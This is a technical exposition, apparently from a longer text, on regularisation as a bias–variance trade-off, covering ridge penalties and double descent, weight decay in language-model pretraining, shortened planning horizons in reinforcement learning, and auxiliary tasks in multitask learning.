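The analyst cannot choose λ by minimising the training loss, because λ = 0 always fits the training examples best. The usual solution is an outer search on held-out data. In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the examples into five parts, trains on four of them with a given λ, and measures the error on the fifth. The analyst does this with each part held out in turn, averages the five errors, repeats the procedure for other values of λ, and retrains on all the data with the value that gave the lowest average. The penalty applies only during training and the held-out score is the plain prediction error, so this is the nested search of Grefenstette and colleagues with λ as the outer setting. The same procedure can set a planning horizon or the weight of an auxiliary task, both of which can also trade bias for variance.

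Cross-validating twenty candidate penalty strengths with five folds requires 100 training runs. Each run uses only four fifths of the data, so the selected penalty tends to be slightly stronger than the full dataset needs. The held-out error is also noisy, but this does little harm when there is only one setting to choose.

### More parameters than examples

In many models, error on new data can fall as the model grows, rise to a peak where the model can only just fit every training example, and then fall again. Researchers call this double descent. The second fall conflicts with the account so far, which suggests that larger models have more variance and should do worse once they are large enough. Double descent can also occur when the dataset grows and the model stays the same size, in which case more data makes the results worse.

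Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, study a linear model with 500 independent features of equal variance, true weights of total length 1 and noise variance 0.25. In this setting the best penalty is

λ = dσ²/‖β‖² = 500 × 0.25 / 1 = 125

whatever the number of examples. Standard formulas give the following expected squared errors on new data, with large-sample approximations for the penalised fit:

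| Training examples | No penalty | Penalty λ = 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 490 | 13.9 | 0.65 |
| 510 | 14.1 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Without a penalty, going from 250 to 490 examples makes the error almost fourteen times as large. The bias–variance formula explains this peak. When there are about as many examples as features, the data hardly vary along some directions, so s is close to zero and the variance σ²/s is very large. With a penalty, the variance along a direction is σ²s/(s + λ)², which is at most σ²/(4λ).

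When there are far fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest norm, which gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero. This solution gives no weight to directions that the examples do not cover, so the fit is biased towards zero even without a penalty.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that in this kind of problem the best-tuned ridge penalty removes double descent, so more data never raises the expected error, whatever the true weights or number of features. They prove a similar result for increasing model size. In their experiments, tuned penalties also removed double descent in convolutional networks, which are neural networks for images. However, the researchers construct a dataset, with noise that varies between examples, on which even the best-tuned ridge penalty gives a higher error after more data.

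### When the best penalty is zero or negative

In overparameterised models, which have more parameters than examples, the best λ can be zero or negative. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) notes that this can happen with many features and moderate noise, and that Kobak and colleagues observed it on real data in 2020.

Adding 20,000 useless features with variance 0.01 to the 500 useful ones has nearly the same effect on the useful weights as a ridge penalty of 20,000 × 0.01 = 200, because the fit can use the useless features to absorb some of the differences between examples. The best total penalty is still about 125, so the best explicit penalty is about 125 − 200 = −75. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives an approximation of this form, which subtracts the shrinkage that the noise features already provide. *Revisiting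 Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) describes the general mechanism. Ridge regression on a finite sample behaves like ridge regression on unlimited data with a larger penalty, and a negative λ can bring that penalty back down.

These cases do not contradict Hoerl and Kennard's theorem, because it compares ridge with a unique, unbiased least-squares fit, and no such fit exists when features outnumber examples. The bias–variance account also still holds if it refers to the total shrinkage and not only to the term the designer adds to the loss. An analyst who searches only positive penalties may miss the best one, and *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) cites work that extends cross-validation to negative values. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) shows that the effect extends beyond linear models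 to some two-layer neural networks.

### Weight decay

The most common penalty in neural networks is weight decay. If the training loss includes (λ/2)‖θ‖², where θ now stands for the network's parameters, a step of gradient descent becomes

θ ← (1 − αλ) · θ − α · ∇L(θ)

so each step shrinks all the parameters slightly before it applies the gradient. Language models usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. AdamW applies the shrinkage outside this rescaling, so its weight decay is no longer exactly the gradient of a ridge penalty.

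The usual setting is λ = 0.1. With a step size of 0.001, shrinkage alone would halve the parameters in about 6,900 steps. With λ = 3.2, it would take about 220.

Language models have traditionally trained on each piece of text once, so overfitting has been a minor concern, but this is changing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation spent on training grows fourfold each year. To imitate a future shortage, they trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (pieces of words). With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the step size and the number of passes.

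The team then also tuned weight decay. The best values were 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion, which are 8 to 32 times the default. With these settings the loss fell steadily as model size increased, as one would expect from the theory of tuned ridge regression. A curve fitted to the four sizes approaches a loss of 3.43 as model size goes to infinity, though four points are few for such an estimate.

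*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) reports a similar gain for a model with 257 million parameters and 100 million distinct training tokens. Its loss on held-out text fell from 3.88 to 3.42, but the better run also used a newly tuned step size and number of passes over the data, so weight decay alone may not explain the gain. The researchers tested weight decay more directly on diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens. When they raised it and kept the other settings at their defaults, the loss fell from 3.60 to 3.48. This gain was smaller, but these models overfit less to begin with.

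Xu and colleagues also tried a different kind of penalty on ordinary language models, a second loss for predicting the next token when some earlier tokens are masked. The masking makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised details of the context. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model that already used strong weight decay, adding this loss lowered the model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

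### What heavy weight decay costs

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured both the cost and the benefit of strong weight decay. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over the data, and compared weight decay of 0.1 and 1.0 with all other settings fixed. They then fitted the formula

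loss = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P · R · N/U

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The first three terms describe the loss if every token were new, and the last is the cost of overfitting. Strong weight decay reduced P by about 70%. But when models saw each token only once, it raised the loss at every compute budget.

This is the pattern of the one-number example, where a strong penalty pays only if there is enough variance to remove. The researchers predicted that with 250 million distinct tokens, strong weight decay would overtake the default at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. They tested this by training the model size and number of passes that their full formula recommended for each setting. The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better:

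| Distinct tokens | Operations | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

With the default weight decay, extra computation soon stopped improving predictions, while with strong weight decay it kept improving them. The two columns compare whole training recipes, so other settings differ too. At 10¹⁹ operations on 250 million tokens, for example, the default run had 3 billion parameters and made two passes over the data, while the strong-decay run had 1 billion and made six.

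*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) provides similar evidence. In one pass over 96 billion tokens, weight decay did not help models with 1 billion parameters and slowed their learning. In 96 passes over 1 billion tokens, it improved the final results of diffusion models.

### Does weight decay act on generalisation or on optimisation?

Weight decay can also help when there is no overfitting to prevent. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, on data it saw about once. The gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without weight decay, but weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss. Reducing variance between datasets would not by itself lower training loss, so weight decay must have had another effect.

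They attribute the gain to the *effective learning rate*, the step size divided by the length of the parameter vector:

effective learning rate = α / ‖θ‖

A step of a given size changes short parameter vectors proportionally more than long ones. Without weight decay, the parameters grow during training, so later steps change the network less. To test this explanation, researchers trained a model without weight decay but adjusted its step size throughout to match the effective learning rate of a run with weight decay. The two loss curves coincided. Weight decay was still useful in practice, because the adjusted run was stable only in high-precision arithmetic and diverged in the lower-precision format that developers normally use.

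*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this much more widely. In 26 comparisons across several architectures, datasets and optimisers, runs with the same effective learning rate had a median difference in loss of 0.0025, even when their step sizes and parameter lengths were very different. Changing only the random starting parameters in a typical run changed the loss by 0.011. When a run without weight decay was matched to one with it, their losses differed by 0.0048. The agreement was much looser in networks with certain normalisation steps removed, so it is an empirical regularity that depends on the network's design.

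The effective learning rate also explains a puzzling pattern. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) shows that a run with weight decay starts with a higher loss than one without it but ends with a lower one. D'Angelo and colleagues use a bound from a simple linear problem to explain this:

excess loss after t steps ≲ (1 − αμ)^t · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + ασ²

Here θ₀ is the starting point, θ* the optimum, μ a lower bound on the curvature of the loss and σ² the noise in the gradients. Larger steps shrink the distance from the optimum faster, but they add noise that hides the progress until the step size falls near the end of training. The paper calls these terms bias and variance too, but they refer to unfinished optimisation and noisy gradients, not to differences between datasets.

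If this account is right, small parameters have no special value in themselves. Liu and colleagues provide direct evidence for this. Late in training, they let the parameters grow faster than they would under weight decay. This lowered the effective learning rate when noise mattered most, and the final loss was lower than with weight decay. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) takes the same view and replaces the constant weight decay coefficient with one that changes during training, which substantially sped up training for several language models.

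The argument extends in part to image classifiers that train for many passes over the data. D'Angelo and colleagues compared networks that ended with the same training loss and parameter length but different test errors. These networks had the same penalised loss, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. The researchers propose that weight decay keeps the training loss from reaching zero, so the gradients stay noisy, and that this noise steers training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to parameter changes. They write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they replace "never" with "seldom".

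The evidence that weight decay improves generalisation comes mainly from training on repeated data, where it lowers loss by much more than the roughly 0.02 typical of a single pass. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, also found that the gap between training and held-out loss shrank steadily as they raised weight decay in a 1-billion-parameter model. A smaller gap is weaker evidence than a lower held-out loss, because the gap can also shrink if the model fits the training data less well.

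These findings are compatible, since an optimiser's path can determine how much a model overfits. It is unclear whether the effective learning rate also explains the large gains on repeated data. Lovelace and colleagues kept the step size fixed, so their stronger weight decay also changed the effective learning rate. Kim and colleagues tuned the step size and still needed heavy weight decay, which makes it less likely that weight decay was only correcting a badly chosen step size. But tuning the step size can't reproduce every effective learning-rate schedule that weight decay creates. An experiment could test this by training on repeated data with different amounts of weight decay but matched effective learning rates, then comparing error on held-out text.

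The link with step size also makes it hard to compare values of λ between papers. In image classifiers and language models, runs with the same product of step size and weight decay often perform similarly. This may be why Lovelace and colleagues found a λ of 1.0 worse than 0.1 in a single pass, while Han and colleagues found values of 0.5 to 1.0 best for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

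When Han and colleagues trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the default weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest held-out loss, 2.609, against 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0. But after further training on reasoning tasks, both models with stronger weight decay did noticeably better than the default, and 0.3 did best. A developer who chose weight decay by held-out loss before this further training would have picked the worst of the three values.

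## Why can planning with a shorter horizon than the true one give a better policy?

An agent that plans far ahead can overfit, much like a model with too many parameters. Suppose it estimates from data how its environment works, then picks the policy with the highest predicted return. The further ahead it plans, the more its choice depends on errors in the estimated model. A shorter horizon introduces bias, but it can reduce the error due to variance by more than the bias adds.

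*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The *evaluation discount factor*, γ_eval, is used in the outer objective to measure how good a policy is. The agent plans with the *guidance discount factor*, γ, which the designer can set anywhere from zero to γ_eval. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 means about 100 steps and 0.9 means about 10.

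The *planning loss* is the difference in value between the best possible policy and the one the agent finds using its estimated model and γ. Both policies are scored in the real environment with γ_eval. If the model were exact, a smaller γ could save computation but could not improve the policy.

### How a long horizon magnifies errors

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action A pays 1 immediately and action B pays nothing. Either action then leads to a good state, which pays 1 at every later step, or to a bad state, which never pays. If B is more likely than A to reach the good state by a margin d, then

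advantage of B over A = d · γ/(1 − γ) − 1

The multiplier γ/(1 − γ) is 99 for a discount of 0.99 and 9 for a discount of 0.9. Suppose γ_eval is 0.99 and the agent estimates d from 200 trials of each action.

If both actions reach the good state half the time, A is better. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.99 wrongly picks B whenever its estimate of d exceeds 0.01, which happens by chance about 40% of the time. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 picks B only if the estimate exceeds 0.11, which happens about 1% of the time.

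Now suppose B reaches the good state 55% of the time, which makes it better by 3.95. The long-horizon agent picks B about 77% of the time, and the short-horizon agent only about 11%. More data would not help the short-horizon agent, because it would choose A even if it knew d exactly. A short horizon therefore helps if the actions have similar long-term effects, and does harm if small differences in those effects matter.

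### A smaller set of policies

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit by counting policies. They fix the states, actions and rewards, let the transition probabilities be anything, and count the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of those probabilities. With γ = 0 there is only one, which always takes the highest immediate reward (assuming no ties). As γ rises, the set gains policies and never loses any. For γ close enough to 1 it contains at least

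|A|^(|S| − 2)

policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

A simple construction proves that the set never loses a policy. If a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9, we can change the environment so that at each step the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11. Every policy is then worth exactly ten times as much at γ = 0.99 as it was in the original environment at γ = 0.9. The ranking of policies is therefore unchanged, and the same policy is optimal in the new environment at γ = 0.99.

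Whatever the data, an agent with a low γ can only choose a policy from the smaller set, so it has fewer chances to pick one that looks good because of an error in the model. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) generated random transition probabilities to estimate how fast the set grows as γ rises. It grew gradually, so γ can adjust the amount of regularisation smoothly.

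### The bound on planning loss

Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound for an agent that knows the rewards and has n samples of every action in every state. If R_max is the largest reward and |Π| the number of policies in the set, then with probability at least 1 − δ

planning loss ≤ R_max · (horizon term + estimation term)

horizon term = 1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)

estimation term = 2/(1 − γ)² · √( log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

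The horizon term, which is the true horizon minus the planning horizon, bounds the loss from ignoring distant rewards. It is zero when γ = γ_eval. The estimation term bounds the loss from errors in the model. It grows with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks with more data. The sum of the two terms is often lowest at an intermediate γ, and this γ increases with more data.

The bound explains the direction of the effect but not its size. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the horizon term alone is 100 − 10 = 90 times the maximum reward, yet no policy can be worth more than 100 times the maximum reward. The bound is also a poor guide to the best horizon. It is lowest at a planning horizon of about √(n/(8L)), where L is the logarithm in the bound. With 10 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, L is about 10, so it would take roughly 8,000 samples of every action in every state for the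 bound to be lowest at a horizon of 10 steps. Below about 50 samples, it is lowest at γ = 0. Arumugam and colleagues found that the bound has a U shape only for a narrow range of data sizes, while the U shape in actual problems is "much more robust".

### Experiments on random problems

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99. Each action could lead to five next states, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. For each problem they created 1,000 datasets of 5 trajectories, and as many of 10, 20 and 50. Each trajectory had ten random actions. They then planned with guidance discounts from 0 to 0.99.

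In a typical problem, planning loss fell and then rose as γ increased, but it stayed below 5, far less than the bound allows. The best γ, averaged over all the problems, rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. By contrast, the bound is lowest at γ = 0 even with 50 trajectories, which give about 25 samples per state and action. The best γ also rose with the amount of data in almost every individual problem, so averaging alone does not explain the pattern.

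In a related test with 2 to 20 samples per state and action, the researchers also scored each policy in the estimated model it came from. That score always improved as γ increased, but the score in the real environment rose and then fell, as test performance does when a supervised model overfits.

A designer can instead choose γ by cross-validation, like the strength of a penalty. Jiang and colleagues used three folds and scored each policy in a model estimated from the held-out part. This method performed close to the best of three fixed discounts at every data size, while each fixed discount did badly at some sizes. However, a policy's value is not a linear function of the transition probabilities, so a model estimated from a small held-out set gives biased scores, which may favour short-sighted policies.

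The same pattern appears when the model is accurate but the agent has too little computation to use it fully. One experiment tested a planner that simulates many possible futures before each move in RockSample, a benchmark whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per move, the planner earned the most reward when it looked an intermediate number of steps ahead, out of at most 20. The best depth rose with the number of simulations.

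Planning for an agent that sometimes acts at random can also limit this kind of overfitting. Arumugam and colleagues tested this while keeping the discount at its true value. Such an agent cannot reliably follow a plan that depends on a precise sequence of moves. Results on similar random problems closely paralleled those for shortening the horizon. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and less was needed as data increased.

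### A lower discount as a penalty

Many agents do not build a model and instead learn values directly. In *temporal-difference learning*, an agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the return from each state s. When it moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, it changes V(s) in proportion to the error

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that using a lower discount here is equivalent to adding a penalty. The error can be rewritten as

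(γ/γ_eval) · [ (γ_eval/γ) · r + γ_eval · V(s′) − V(s) − 2λV(s) ], with λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ)

The last term in the brackets is the slope of a penalty λV(s)² on large value estimates. The other terms are the usual error at the true discount, with rewards multiplied by γ_eval/γ. The factor in front of the brackets makes the steps smaller. For example, learning with a discount of 0.9 gives exactly the same estimates at every step as learning with a discount of 0.99, a penalty of λ = 0.05, rewards 10% larger and steps 9% smaller.

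If the agent stores a separate value for each state and visits all states equally often, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a ridge penalty on the stored values. Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount factor and an ordinary ridge penalty gave similar improvements on random 4 × 4 grids when data were scarce. Both helped less when the data covered some states much more than others. They helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, because a short record then represented the whole grid poorly.

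They also trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored them on total undiscounted reward. A discount of about 0.99 worked best at 200,000 steps, and with fewer steps, lower values generally worked better. In these tasks the discount and the ridge penalty no longer gave similar gains, and the more helpful of the two differed by task.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, explain why uneven data are a problem. They prove that lowering the discount gives the same optimal policy as keeping the true discount and changing the estimated transition probabilities T to

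(1 − ε) · T + ε · q, with ε = (γ_eval − γ)/γ_eval

where q is any one distribution over next states, used for every state and action. The q part adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it does not affect which action is best.

Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives ε = 1/11, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation drawn from q for every ten real ones. An action with 1,000 observations gets 100 imaginary ones, while an action with 10 gets one. This prior therefore has the same influence everywhere, whereas a sensible prior would have more influence where data are scarce. Rathnam and colleagues found that a prior worth a fixed number of observations for each action did better than a lower discount factor across their test environments.

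### Pessimism in offline learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. It may overestimate the value of actions that the data rarely cover, so many methods are deliberately pessimistic about them. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a lower discount factor is itself a form of pessimism. Planning with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ_eval instead of γ_eval gives the policy that does best in the worst case, where each step has probability ε of moving the agent to a state drawn from the least favourable distribution.

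The theorem of Rathnam and colleagues holds for any distribution q, so jumps to the best state would lead to the same policy as jumps to the worst. The equivalence therefore does not show that a lower discount makes an agent avoid poorly covered actions in particular. Hu and colleagues call the pessimism from a lower discount coarse, because a single number affects all states and actions, and they note that it does not match the best offline methods.

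Their experiments do show large gains on poor data. They trained simulated robots on 50 trajectories of medium quality, with up to 100 fragments of random behaviour added. The scores below are for TD3+BC, an offline method that keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. They run from roughly 0 to 100 and are averages over three training runs:

| Robot | Random fragments | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.95 |
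|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The lower discount prevented a near-total failure on noisy data for Walker2d and Hopper, but on clean data it lowered Walker2d's score by about ten points. It made little difference for HalfCheetah.

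### Which problems suit a short horizon

The best horizon also depends on the structure of the problem. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, build on two measures from earlier work. The *action variation*, written D here, is the largest difference that a choice of action can make to the probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 2. The *value variation*, K, is the largest difference in value between two states under the policy that is optimal for γ. If γ_eval is high enough that raising it further would not change the best policy, the loss from a short horizon with a perfect model is at most

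(D/2) · K · (γ_eval − γ) / [ (1 − γ_eval) · (1 − γ_eval · (1 − D/2)) ]

If actions have no effect on the next state, D is zero and an agent loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. With discounts of 0.99 and 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible D and K give the earlier figure of 90. With D = 0.1 and K = 2, the limit falls to about 15. Lefebvre and Durand tighten this formula by counting only the states where the short-horizon policy differs from the best one, and they add a similar bound for the effect of model errors. A designer can't use these formulas to calculate the best γ, because they require the true model.

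They also argue that short horizons are more useful when an agent cannot fully observe its situation. In 10,000 random problems with ten states each, they merged the states into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. The more they merged, the less an agent tended to lose by planning with a low discount factor. They then trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98. The highest gave the best results when observations were exact. With moderate noise, a lower one could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

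The loss from a short horizon can be very large even with unlimited data. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a task in which a greedy action earns a reward of 1 at each step but triggers a large penalty at the end. An agent that counts only the rewards before the penalty always takes the greedy action, and its loss grows with the size of the penalty.

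### Long horizons with plenty of data

Stability is another reason, besides overfitting, to shorten a horizon. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that use neural networks are generally much more stable with a discount below 1, even if the task has no discounting.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that long horizons cause problems even when data are abundant. They trained offline agents on four difficult simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps. Standard methods often stopped improving far below full success, and larger networks did not solve the problem. The paper attributes this partly to temporal-difference learning, which trains each value estimate towards another estimate one step later, so errors accumulate from step to step.

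They tested this explanation on a task in which an agent must remember a long sequence of correct actions. One version learned from estimates one step ahead, and the other added up 64 real rewards before using an estimate. The correct values were the same for both and neither used a discount, but the one-step version's learned values had much larger errors. Adding up several real rewards also substantially improved many results on the robot tasks. This method shortens the chain of estimates without ignoring later rewards, but it relies on the recorded behaviour being close to optimal over short stretches.

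## When does training on a second task lower error on the first?

A designer can also change the inner objective by adding another task to it. Suppose a network must learn to steer a car from camera images. The designer can give it extra outputs that predict where the edges and centre of the road are, train all the outputs together, and ignore the extra ones once the car is driving. Researchers call these extra tasks *auxiliary tasks*.

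In the usual design, the tasks share the lower layers of the network, which turn the input into a list of features. Each task also has its own output layer, or head, which computes a prediction from those features. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses:

L = L_main + λ · L_aux

Training updates the shared parameters with the gradient ∇L_main + λ∇L_aux, so the auxiliary task affects which features the network learns. It updates each head using only that head's own loss. The goal is low main-task error on new data, so the auxiliary loss matters only through its effect on the shared features.

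### Related tasks narrow the choice

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained networks to steer using simulated road images. A network with eight extra outputs for related tasks had 16% less steering error than the best network trained on steering alone, although both were trained on the same images. Caruana argues that many different features can fit a small training set for one task, but fewer of them also fit the other tasks, so the extra labels push training towards features that are useful for several tasks.

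Training on a second task can lower error on the first when both tasks need the same feature and their labels have independent noise. The network can then average out some of the noise, as if it had more data. A second task can also help when a feature is hard to learn from the first task but easy to learn from the second, because the shared layers can learn the feature from the second task and the network can use it for the first.

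Extra outputs might also help for reasons unrelated to the information in their labels, such as adding noise to the gradients or changing the effective step size. To test this, Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the training examples, which kept their overall distribution but broke their connection to the inputs. Performance fell to about the level of single-task training, so the gain depended on the information in the labels.

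Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, turned the idea into a bound. Suppose n tasks share k features, which a network with W weights computes from the input. For a given accuracy, the number of examples needed for each task grows at most in proportion to

k + W/n

The tasks share the examples needed to learn the W feature weights, but each task still needs enough examples of its own to fit its head. With k = 10 and W = 10,000, the expression k + W/n, where n is the number of tasks, is 10,010 for one task, 5,010 for two and 110 for a hundred. Adding one auxiliary task can therefore roughly halve the number of examples each task needs, at best. If the features are already fixed, there are no shared weights to learn, so the other tasks make no difference.

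The bound assumes that some set of features suits all the tasks, and it applies only to their average error. It therefore doesn't show whether a particular auxiliary task will help the main task, whose error may rise even as the average falls.

### An exact answer for linear regression

Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning*, answer that question exactly for linear regression. Each of N training inputs has d normally distributed features and two labels, one for each task. The tasks have true weights w_m and w_a, and their labels have independent noise with variances σ_m² and σ_a². The learner fits a single set of weights to both:

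ŵ = argmin over w of ‖Xw − y_m‖² + λ‖Xw − y_a‖²

This is an extreme form of sharing, because the model has to make the same prediction for both tasks. The solution is a weighted average of the two separate least-squares fits, ŵ_m and ŵ_a:

ŵ = (ŵ_m + λŵ_a) / (1 + λ)

On its own, the main fit is unbiased and its predictions have variance vσ_m², where v = d/(N − d − 1). The auxiliary fit has variance vσ_a² but is centred on the wrong weights. Let D be the average squared difference between the two tasks' true predictions on a new input. The average of the two fits then has

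variance = v · (σ_m² + λ²σ_a²) / (1 + λ)²

bias² = λ²D / (1 + λ)²

The noise in new labels is the same either way, so the auxiliary task helps when variance and squared bias together are below vσ_m². Multiplying by (1 + λ)² and cancelling terms gives the condition

λ · [D + v(σ_a² − σ_m²)] < 2vσ_m²

With equal weights (λ = 1) and noise of variance 1 in both tasks, this reduces to D < 2v. If d = 20 and there are 50 examples, v is 20/29 = 0.69, and the auxiliary task helps if D is below about 1.38. The tasks can then differ by more than the noise in a typical label. With 500 examples, v is 20/479 = 0.042, and D must be below about 0.08. The extra examples reduce the variance of the main fit, so the auxiliary task has less variance to remove, but they don't change D.

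A smaller λ relaxes the condition, and some positive λ always satisfies it, just as a small enough ridge penalty improves on least squares. The auxiliary loss is in fact a close relative of the ridge penalty, because

‖Xw − y_a‖² = ‖X(w − ŵ_a)‖² + a constant

It penalises predictions that differ from those of the auxiliary fit, whereas ridge regression penalises distance from zero. The best weight is

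λ* = vσ_m² / (vσ_a² + D)

The table gives the expected error above the unavoidable noise for d = 20 and unit noise. Training on the main task alone gives 0.69 with 50 examples and 0.042 with 500.

| Examples | Squared distance D | Error with λ = 1 | Best λ | Error with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.29 | 0.032 |
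| 500 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.040 |

With 500 examples and D = 1, the best weight lowers the error by only about 4%, while equal weights make it more than six times as large.

In this set-up every input has both labels, so increasing N adds data for both tasks. A separate, larger dataset for the auxiliary task would reduce the variance of the auxiliary fit but not D. With 50 main examples, D = 1 and unlimited auxiliary data, the best average of the two fits has an error of 0.41, compared with 0.49 in the table.

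With several auxiliary tasks, the bias depends on the distance between w_m and the weighted average of the auxiliary weights. Two tasks that differ from the main one in opposite directions can cancel each other's bias, so a designer who judges each task separately may reject a useful pair. Liu and colleagues show how to compute the best task weighting when the noise levels and true weights are known.

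In practice they are unknown. The researchers propose estimating them from the training data and prove that the resulting task weights approach the best ones as the data grows. With little data, however, noise makes the tasks look further apart than they are. For two identical tasks with 50 examples, the estimate of D averages 0.8, when the true value is zero. Using that estimate would set λ to about 0.46, when the best value is 1. This mistake raises the error only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.39, compared with 0.69 without the auxiliary task.

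### Why a wide linear network gains nothing

A network with separate heads doesn't have to make the same prediction for every task. In a linear network, the shared layer is a matrix B that turns d inputs into q features, and the head for task t is a list of q weights, a_t. The task's overall weights are then

w_t = B · a_t

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, found that the width q determines whether the tasks can help each other. With two tasks and q = 2, the network can store the main task's least-squares fit in the first column of B and the auxiliary task's in the second, and each head can select its task's column. Both tasks then have the lowest training loss they could reach separately, so no other setting has a lower total.

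This works whenever q is at least the number of tasks. If the inputs determine each least-squares fit uniquely, as Liu and colleagues assume, every optimum gives those same fits. The main task's predictions are therefore the same with or without the auxiliary task, whatever the value of λ. A linear network's optimum can pass information between tasks only if the network is narrow, with q smaller than the number of tasks.

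With q = 1, the weights of both tasks must lie along a single direction, which each head can scale or reverse. An auxiliary task whose true weights are −2 times those of the main task therefore fits perfectly, although it would be a bad choice in the regression above, where both tasks get the same prediction.

A narrow shared layer adds bias when the two tasks' weight vectors point in different directions. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and only two of them matter. The main task has weights of 1 and 0.2 on these features, and the auxiliary task has 1 and −0.2. With plenty of data and equal task weights, the best shared direction uses only the first feature, which gives the main task a squared bias of 0.2² = 0.04. With 20 features, unit noise and 500 examples, training on the main task alone gives a variance of only 0.042, so the bias offsets nearly all of the variance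 that sharing could remove. With 50 examples the variance is 0.69, so sharing could reduce the error much more.

No exact formula is known for the expected error of these narrow networks at a finite sample size. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error, and the auxiliary task helps whenever the bound is below the single-task error. For the bound to be that low, q directions must capture most of what the tasks have in common, and this shared signal must be strong compared with the noise.

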